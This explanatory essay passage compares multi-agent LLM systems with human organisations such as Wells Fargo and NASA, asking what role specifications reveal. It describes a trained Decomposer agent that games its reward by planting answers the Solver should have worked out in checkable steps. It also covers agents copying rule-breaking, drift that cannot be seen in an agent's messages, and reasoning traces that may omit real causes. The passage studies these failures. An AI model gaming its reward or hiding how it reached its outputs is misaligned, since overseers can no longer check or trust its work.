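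In a later, more direct test of the value of a hierarchy, Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, some had specific roles, and some had to take assignments from an agent designated as chief executive. The choice of structure "did not make much difference", and all the games were bad. The result doesn't show whether the agents obeyed the chief executive.

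### How the causes differ from those in companies

The gaps between assigned roles and actual behavior in these systems resemble those in companies. One component is assigned the final decision while another determines the answer, and components do what the system rewards even when that breaks a written rule. But the causes are only partly the same.

Training on final answers resembles Wells Fargo's sales goals because both reward a result regardless of how it was achieved. The bank's employees knew they were breaking the rules, but the Decomposer's results can be explained without assuming that it knew this about itself. Training made planted answers more probable because they led to reward. Employees may stop cheating once the bank abolishes the goals, but a trained model keeps its tendencies until somebody trains it again.

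Human organizations also lose context, but the problem is more extreme for AI agents. When NASA's reviews reduced a day of argument to two pages, the engineers who had taken part still remembered the argument. If a summary omits a restriction, the agent that receives it may have no other way to learn that the restriction exists.

Vaid's agents copied one another, as newcomers at a factory do, but nobody punished those that didn't. Copies of a model also behave alike without influencing one another. In one of Anthropic's early tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. So if ten agents break a rule in the same way, they may not have learned it from one another. To find out, a researcher needs to compare them, as Vaid did, with agents that have not seen the others' work.

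Such comparisons are the main advantage of studying AI systems. Nobody could repeat the night before the Challenger launch with one sentence of the discussion changed, but Vaid could give the same problem to hundreds of agents and change a single label. The logs are also much fuller than any company's minutes, but they don't show whether a Reader used the passage or its memory. It answers "yes" the same way in both cases, so nobody could have found its drift by reading its messages. The written reasoning that some models produce can help, but it may leave out what caused the output.

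### What a role specification shows about a system's aims

A role specification is good evidence of what its designers wanted, and the parts that are in code also show some of what the system can't do. The specification is much weaker evidence of what the system will do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that developers can't tell from a system's design alone which kinds of failure it is most likely to have.

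The "aim" of the Decomposer and Solver could mean several things. The designers wanted correct answers that the Solver had worked out in steps, so that somebody could check them. The reward favoured correct answers of any kind. The trained system tended to produce correct answers by having the Decomposer plant them. The specification describes only what the designers wanted. Researchers can learn what the reward favoured by examining the training, and what the system tends to do by changing its inputs and observing the results, as they did when they changed Mount Diablo's location to Nevada.

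None of this requires the system to have intentions. The training process generated different outputs and kept the ones that earned a reward. The researchers set up that process, and it ended before they tested the finished system. Someone who reads intentions from conduct might say that the system wanted correct answers and found a way to get them. To support that claim, one would have to block the planted answers in the finished system and see whether it found another way to answer correctly without more training. The experiments with the penalty don't test this, because the penalty was part of the training.

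Any of this counts as drift only when judged against the specification. By reward alone, the Decomposer that planted answers was the better one. Planting answers was a fault only because the designers had assigned answering to the Solver.
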